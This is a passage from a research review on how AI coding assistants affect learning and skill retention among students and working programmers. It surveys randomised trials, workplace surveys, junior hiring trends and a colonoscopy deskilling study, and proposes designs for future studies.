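| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-year students | ChatGPT | Recall of the tasks | Minutes and 48 hours later | Lower both times |
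| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 aged 10–17 | Code generator | Programming | Straight after the course and a week later | No clear difference |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 students | ChatGPT or hint tutor | Programming knowledge | After the exercise | No clear difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults | GPT-5 | Fractions | Minutes later | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 high school students | Open or guarded GPT-4 | Mathematics exam | After practice | Lower with open, level with guarded |
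| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | GPT-4.1 | Questions on the case | Minutes later | Level or slightly higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | ChatGPT | Knowledge of the subject | Minutes and a week later | Higher both times |

Differences in how much people delegated to the AI explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 61% of the students who used AI only asked it to explain things or comment on their work, and 9% only had it write for them. In the fractions experiment, most participants asked for answers, and the average effect was the opposite. Cruces and colleagues found that people who used the assistant heavily did much better afterwards only if they had also put sustained effort into the task themselves.

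In all of these trials, as in Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use, people chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated to it may already have been weaker or less interested. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid this problem by randomly assigning some AI users to be steered toward learning, through AI tutors with guardrails, written advice or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, the steered group did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, so how people use AI does affect what they learn. Bassner and colleagues' trial, the only one of the six about programming, was one of the two exceptions, so the evidence that steering helps programmers in particular is weak.

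Students may learn less with AI partly because they spend less time. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users stopped a third sooner, while Contractor and Reyes's students took equally long with or without AI. Outside the laboratory, most students who can finish sooner probably do. Rismanchian and colleagues studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by McGraw Hill, where several of them work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would turn a 60% success rate into about 53%. The interval for that fall is 2% to 44%,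 and the researchers didn't observe who used AI. Still, it's hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems a student can paste. But saved time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's AI group spent nearly as long as the others and learned less.

Programmers who delegate code to AI do worse mainly on tests of that particular code, and hardly worse on tests of general programming knowledge at the end of a course. The Trio quiz is an exception, as it covered general ideas about the library and the AI group still did worse. But those participants used Trio only once, for half an hour. A student who delegates one exercise in a course can still learn the material from lectures, classmates and later exercises, provided she does those exercises herself.

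The little evidence there is suggests that the delay before the test matters less than one might expect. The loss in the C trial was about the same after two days, and the gain in Contractor and Reyes's trial was somewhat smaller after a week. No trial here tested people after more than a week, so none can show whether a learner who delegates to AI for a year catches up at work or falls further behind.

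The results don't vary consistently with the type of learner. Children who used a code generator showed no measurable loss, while graduate students who used an agent lost a good deal of understanding, but the studies differed as much in their tools, tasks and tests as in their participants. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give beginners and experienced programmers the same task and tool.

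### Tools meant to keep the learning

Researchers have tested guarded tutors more than any other design. *Iris* (2024) reported that students liked Iris, the tutor in the Munich trial, and called for an experiment comparing it with ChatGPT and with no AI. Bassner and colleagues ran that experiment, and Iris users learned no more than either of the other groups. Students who used Bastani and colleagues' tutor also did no better than those who practiced without AI. Guarded tutors therefore seem safe for learning, but neither trial supports choosing one over ordinary practice to learn more.

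Many newer tutors have so far been evaluated only by asking students for their opinions. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes one that gave hints based on the course materials. Over four weeks, students reported that it was helpful, though some tried to get complete solutions out of it. Five of the students using Balepur and colleagues' syntax chatbot also tried to get it to write the code. If a tutor refuses, students can usually turn to another chatbot.

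Records from real courses are harder to interpret. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied a web development course in which students could get AI-written hints after an incorrect answer. The hints were often associated with better results on the same exercise. But students who had received hints in a part of the course were less likely to solve that part's final-project exercise, which offered no hints. They may have come to depend on the hints, but struggling students would also have received more of them, since hints followed mistakes. The researchers also found differences between students on project steps begun before the first hint, and the hints can't have caused those differences.

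Teaching students how to prompt AI is cheaper than building an AI tutor. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a compulsory introductory course, in which a brief lesson led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Better prompts don't guarantee more learning, but the trial was well designed to test whether they help, because students took a paper test in a supervised exam about six weeks after the lesson.

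*AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated narrated animations that showed beginners what happens as a program runs, using an analogy such as searching boxes for a rabbit. Students were randomly assigned to get either the animations or the same explanations as text. Among 151 students in Delft, the animations raised scores on exercises done straight afterwards by 5.4 points, mostly because of one topic. Among 961 students in Toronto, they made no overall difference, and final exam scores did not differ at either university. Since every student got an explanation, the study can't show whether generated explanations are better than none.

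Another approach is to give learners more to do. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial comparing an ordinary chat assistant, an assistant acting as a teacher, and a version with a workbench where learners write, run and debug code. A week later, everyone attempted two new problems that required variants or combinations of the algorithms they had practised, which is a better test of skill than a recall quiz. The workbench group improved most, among both stronger and weaker students. But all the groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the workbench was better than learning without AI.

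Mehra and colleagues' SHIELD, which questions developers about their agent's changes, has not yet been tested in a user study. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, the agent summarised its edits and showed them for approval, but its users still understood less. This suggests that explanations alone aren't enough and supports SHIELD's emphasis on asking developers questions. SHIELD can base its first estimate of what a developer knows on code she wrote without AI. Developers who have always delegated have written very little such code, so SHIELD may be hardest to use with the people who may need it most.

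Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could also write shorter code, or ask users who have only pasted in the requirements to review the code and write a more technical request, but they haven't tested either change. Students in their trial praised the agent's speed, so companies that sell agents may see little reason to slow their customers down.

### Completion tools

None of these trials tests a completion tool on its own. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' generator wrote code on request, which is closer to a chat assistant. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) found that students made more progress in an existing codebase with Copilot, but they could take code from its chat as well as accept suggestions as they typed, so the effect of completion alone is unknown. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that Copilot improved students' performance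 on such tasks without a matching improvement in their understanding of the code. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) does focus on completion, but it uses attention checks and behavioral signals to measure how critically people treat the suggestions, not what they learn.

Shen and Tamkin's expectation that completion tools would do more harm than their chat assistant therefore remains a guess. One could argue the opposite, since a programmer who accepts one line at a time at least sees where each line goes in the program. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same editor, turn on completion suggestions for one, block chat and agents for both, and test everyone without AI some weeks later. Many people who learned to program with completion tools are already working.

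## Evidence from people at work over months and years

Most of the learning trials lasted a few hours at most, and many of their participants were students. Working programmers use AI tools for years, on code they have to maintain, with managers and deadlines. Researchers have studied them mainly by asking them questions. There is now a fair amount of evidence about how their work has changed and what they think of it, but very little about what they can still do without AI.

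### Six months with AI assistants

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked the same engineers the same questions twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. Surveys such as Stack Overflow's don't do this. Of the 158 eligible engineers who completed the first questionnaire, 95 also completed the second. All of them were using AI assistants at the time. They came from many countries, though about two in five lived in New Zealand.

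The engineers rated how AI had changed the time they spent on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). They also rated its effect on three aspects of their working experience, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). On both scales, 3 meant "about the same".

| Average rating, engineers who answered twice | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Time spent writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
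| Time spent refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Time spent reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Time spent testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Time spent debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Speed of feedback on their work | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Ability to concentrate without interruption | 3.54 | 3.36 |

By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. The first figure was already 80% in October, so it reflects having the tools more than any change over the six months. None of the six tasks changed significantly on its own. But when Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging, the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.006). The average for the three checking tasks was still 2.92, so the engineers thought AI had saved them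 less time on checking than on the other three, but not that they were checking more than before AI.

This is odd, because other researchers have found that people spend a lot of time checking AI output. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers don't count reading a suggestion before accepting it as "reviewing". They propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, for directing the tool, evaluating its output and correcting it. This covers more than code review, because an engineer directs the tool before there is any code to review. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

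Vella and Blincoe contrast this with older research on automation, in which operators who passively watched a system were slow to take over when it failed. An engineer who directs an assistant prompt by prompt is more active, which might protect her skill better, but a questionnaire can't show whether it does.

In both questionnaires, 84% said AI had made them more productive. Ratings for the speed of feedback improved significantly, while those for mental effort and concentration fell slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The share who rated at least one of these three aspects as worse because of AI rose from 14% to 27%, or about 12 more people. Vella and Blincoe call this a productivity-experience paradox. "Paradox" seems strong, since the average rating for every aspect stayed above the midpoint and most engineers still thought AI had improved their working day.

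These findings are all perceptions, as Vella and Blincoe did not test anyone's skill. Their questionnaires asked about skill development, but they left those answers out of this paper. Some comments still mention it. One engineer said AI had been "a level up on understanding new concepts", while another said it destroyed the process of learning something new. People can be badly wrong about how AI affects them, as METR's first trial showed with speed. Engineers who had become disillusioned with AI may also have ignored the second questionnaire. Of those who answered both, 82% had changed their mix of tools in between, so the study doesn't show the effect of any one tool over the six months.

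### What engineers say about their own skills

In August 2025, when many of its staff were handing more work to agents, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work with its agent, Claude Code (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). The records don't depend on anyone's memory. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without a person stepping in rose from about 10 to about 21 per session, and the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks became somewhat harder over the same period, so easier requests don't explain the change.

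An engineer who steps in less often gets less practice on each task. But more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so they were mostly supervising.

In the interviews, several engineers worried about losing the incidental learning that Mehra and colleagues described. One used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI, and can't recall the details in conversations with colleagues. Since the tools were new, this is closer to a skill that never formed than to one that was lost, though people would probably call it skill loss. Another engineer was sure their skills were "atrophying" but didn't mind, because they thought the skills could come back if needed.

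Anthropic calls the main worry the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, but here the engineers are making it about their own work. Some of them occasionally solve a problem by hand to maintain their skills.

Others said their skills had broadened. One engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. The engineer told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it," which suggests that the engineer's range of work had grown more than their range of skill.

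Anthropic doesn't say how many people held each view. Its employees also answered under their own names about a product their company sells, so they had a reason to be positive. That makes the productivity figures less trustworthy but the admissions of fading skill somewhat more credible.

For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Of those surveyed, 93% used AI several times a day, and 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it.

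"Verify" can mean only reading the code, which was the most common method (78%). Fewer than half ran automated tests. One interviewee had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check that it worked, but couldn't check the code. Almost two thirds of the respondents agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without testing it properly, so many of them seem to trust their colleagues less than themselves.

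A developer with one or two years' experience admitted to occasionally adding AI-generated code to the shared project without adequate review, and said, "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". This does not necessarily contradict the survey, since someone who "often" verifies code sometimes doesn't.

AI tools can produce too much code to review realistically. Another interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, 65,000 lines would take about 20 full working days.

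When asked which problems they had met, 64% of respondents ticked skill degradation or weaker problem-solving. The same percentage said AI had helped them significantly in learning new concepts or technologies. One person might know more technologies than before and be worse at debugging in all of them. But respondents chose from a list that included skill degradation, so they didn't have to think of it themselves, and some may have had colleagues in mind. Jahan and colleagues point out that the answers don't establish any measurable change in ability.

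### Juniors with an agent in unfamiliar code

If experienced people rely on skills they built before AI, its effects should be easiest to see in people who have never worked without it. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) gave a debugging task to ten such engineers in the United States, aged 22 to 24 and with no more than a year of full-time experience. The researchers wanted a task that required the judgment that comes with experience, so they had five senior engineers propose and rank candidates. In the task they used, three separate bugs made a web application freeze without showing an error message.

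The juniors had 30 minutes and could use Cursor, an editor that can answer questions about the code or change it. Five fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none.

The two who did worst both knew little about React, the library the application used. One kept prompting the agent without reading its changes, and compared this to "free-falling". The other was wary of letting it change code in a language they didn't know well, spent the time on conceptual questions, and later thought they should have used the agent more. Feng and colleagues describe juniors in unfamiliar code as swinging between over-reliance and avoidance. Some of this reflects differences between people, but two juniors who preferred to ask questions switched to having the agent make the changes, and several said they wouldn't have used AI if they'd had more time. In code they knew, the same juniors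 gave the tool small jobs and checked the results.

The senior engineers said they handled unfamiliar code differently, by asking AI for an overview or the path a request takes through the program, or by checking their expectations against its answer. But the seniors never did the debugging task, so the comparison is between what juniors did under time pressure and what seniors said they usually do, and most people describe their habits as more careful than they are.

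The juniors' average confidence that they could code without AI was 3.3 out of 5 after the task, down from 3.9 before it, and six of the ten lowered their rating. The task may have shown them how much they depended on the agent, or the bugs may just have been hard. It is difficult to tell which, because there was no comparison group that worked without AI.

How much practice these engineers get also depends on their employers. Of the 20 juniors and seniors in the study, 16 said their company actively encouraged AI use, and some had to use particular tools. Five more seniors, who hadn't worked on the task, reviewed the juniors' prompts and could see where a junior's reasoning had gone wrong. One pointed out a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept asking for a fix after five failures. Feng and colleagues propose that teams review prompts along with code, with juniors explaining the important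 ones, but they haven't tested whether this helps juniors learn.

### The path from junior to senior

Absorption, in which agents take over juniors' small jobs, matters because those jobs used to lead to larger ones. A senior engineer interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* remembered doing minor chores without complaint and working through tutorials on his own. When colleagues noticed, they trusted him with harder tasks. According to the paper, AI is eroding the early steps of this path, in which people do chores, make mistakes and learn from them what not to do.

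A startup founder in South Korea let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and reported "no impact whatsoever". He doubted that a junior could do anything better than an AI subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70). He had learned his trade on the kind of routine work juniors do, and admitted that nobody knows where the next seniors will come from. But he judged the effect by productivity within a few months, and a firm that stops training people might not notice the harm until its seniors leave.

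An engineer at a large company, however, said that what juniors did and learned there hadn't really changed, except that they now had AI available. The researchers suggest that formal training at large companies protects juniors from being bypassed. This is plausible, but it rests on one person from each kind of company.

A team at a mid-sized company deliberately planned the first tasks it gives newcomers. A newcomer starts by finding something tiny to fix, such as a missing period in a live product, and takes the correction through review and release. An agent could correct the period in seconds, but the team assigns the task so that the newcomer learns how its work gets done. Later tasks are larger and come without instructions on how to solve them, and eventually the newcomer has to find a problem as well as fix it.

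Juniors have also learned by asking colleagues questions, and several interview studies found signs that AI is replacing some of these conversations. A senior at Anthropic was sad that juniors came with questions less often, though they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 software professionals from four companies in February 2026 and found that they increasingly consulted AI instead of colleagues, which weakened mentoring and learning from peers. A junior interviewed by Feng and colleagues had a mentor who finished by recommending ChatGPT for any further questions.

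Asking an AI tool instead of a colleague is probably an improvement for facts about a programming language, since the answer comes at once and nobody is interrupted. It works less well for the reasons behind a team's decisions, which are often not written down. Senior programmers also used to learn from a junior's questions what the junior hadn't understood, and they lose that when the junior asks the tool.

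None of these interviews can show that today's juniors will become worse seniors. The eight juniors in the Korean study were students or recent graduates, and most of what they described happened at university. One had received the same grade in two courses in the same field but felt he had learned much more in the one where he hadn't relied on ChatGPT. His teachers couldn't have seen that difference in his grades, but he was judging his own learning from memory.

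### Fewer junior jobs

Juniors can't climb the path if nobody hires them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* gives several figures:

- The 15 largest US technology companies advertised 25% fewer entry-level jobs in 2024 than in 2023.
- The number of programmers employed in the United States fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025.
- Job advertisements in South Korea's IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for entry-level positions.

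Only the first figure measures a fall in junior hiring. The Korean fall covers every level of experience, so it fits a general slump as well as the replacement of juniors. The 4.4% is hard to interpret without the share in earlier years. The 27.5% covers people whom US statisticians class as computer programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code. Software developers, who also do the design, are a separate and much larger occupation in these statistics, and their numbers hardly fell. This could be a sign of skill shift, with employers keeping the jobs that include design. But the number of computer programmers had already been shrinking for about two decades before ChatGPT.

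The drop in junior hiring also has other possible explanations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and investors became less willing to pay for growth. A US tax change that took effect that year made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years. Changes like these may explain why conditions for juniors had begun to worsen before ChatGPT existed. In South Korea, strong job protection makes it easier for companies to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff, so a downturn hurts newcomers most, whatever its cause.

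*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, addresses part of this problem using US payroll records. It compares workers whose jobs differ in exposure to AI, controlling for changes that affected a whole company, such as a hiring freeze. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development, still fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. This is better evidence that AI plays some part. But the end of the pandemic boom may have hit young programmers harder than other young staff at the same company, and the method can't fully separate that from the effect of AI.

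Whatever the cause, people who weren't hired in 2024 are missing out on work experience. If it takes about six years to become a senior engineer, companies would start to notice a shortage of senior engineers around 2030. By then, agents might have improved enough that companies need fewer, or companies might find that they stopped training the people needed to check the agents' work. Hiring figures can't show which will happen because they don't measure skills.

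### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

A decline in experts' skills has been measured only outside programming. The colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, covered four centers in Poland that had begun using software to point out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared procedures that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

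The fall in the detection rate, from 28.4% to 22.4%, is based on 795 unaided procedures before the change and 648 afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

The study can't show that AI caused the decline. The researchers didn't assign the software at random or compare these centers with ones that hadn't adopted it. If detection in similar centers without AI had dropped by four points over the same months, because of the season or a change in which patients came, only two of the six points would remain unexplained. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the centers had recorded.

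The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because a rate that was high partly through luck will tend to fall over the next three months, with or without AI.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill. The researchers suggested that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American. A doctor who has stopped looking as hard can start again immediately, without the practice needed to recover a lost ability to spot small growths. The effect on the patient being examined is the same either way, but the distinction matters when deciding whether doctors need retraining or a reminder.

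The review describes the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. The result may also not apply well to programmers. The colonoscopy software only marks the screen, and the doctor still performs the whole procedure, while a coding agent can do all the writing and debugging, so programmers might lose more skill. Programmers also have time to reread a change or run it again, which a doctor mostly doesn't have during a colonoscopy.

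### What a study of programmers would need

An equivalent study would test experienced programmers without AI before and after some months of using it, alongside a comparison group. The longer studies that Vella and Blincoe review measured other things. A bank surveyed its staff repeatedly over a six-week trial, a three-week randomised trial compared developers' beliefs before and after, and the large company trials counted finished tasks. Vella and Blincoe also cite a review of 39 studies of AI assistants and developer productivity, most of which didn't follow people over time. None of the workplace studies covered here tested programmers' unaided skill, though there may be a long study that did.

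Such a study would be harder to run than in medicine. Hospitals can record whether a doctor found an adenoma in each colonoscopy, and colonoscopies are much alike. Programming tasks vary far more, and nobody can debug the same fault twice as if it were new. Researchers would need two sets of problems of similar difficulty, with half of the participants starting on each set. They should also pay for correct answers, so that a drop in effort doesn't look like a drop in skill.

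They would need a lot of people as well. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each of two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where d is the effect size that the researchers want to be able to detect. With that many people, they have about an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. For a modest loss of d = 0.3, they would need about 178 people per group. Testing everyone at the start as well would help, because it removes much of the difference between strong and weak programmers. If scores on the first and second tests correlate at 0.7, about 91 per group would be enough. That is still almost twice what Vella and Blincoe would have had if they had split their 95 engineers into two groups.

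The biggest problem is that most programmers already use AI, so it is too late to test their skills before they start. A trial could avoid this problem by assigning a random half of regular users to weekly sessions without AI. If AI use erodes skill and practice preserves it, that half should have stronger skills at the end. The trial would also test the habit of practising without AI, which some engineers at Anthropic have adopted. Many developers in METR's second trial didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI, but they might accept one session a week more easily.

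Some companies could still run the original version. Three of the seniors Feng and colleagues interviewed, all at financial-technology companies, said their employers didn't allow coding agents. A company like that could test its programmers before lifting the ban, then give agents to randomly chosen teams first, much as Microsoft did with Copilot in 2022. It could test everyone again before the remaining teams get them.
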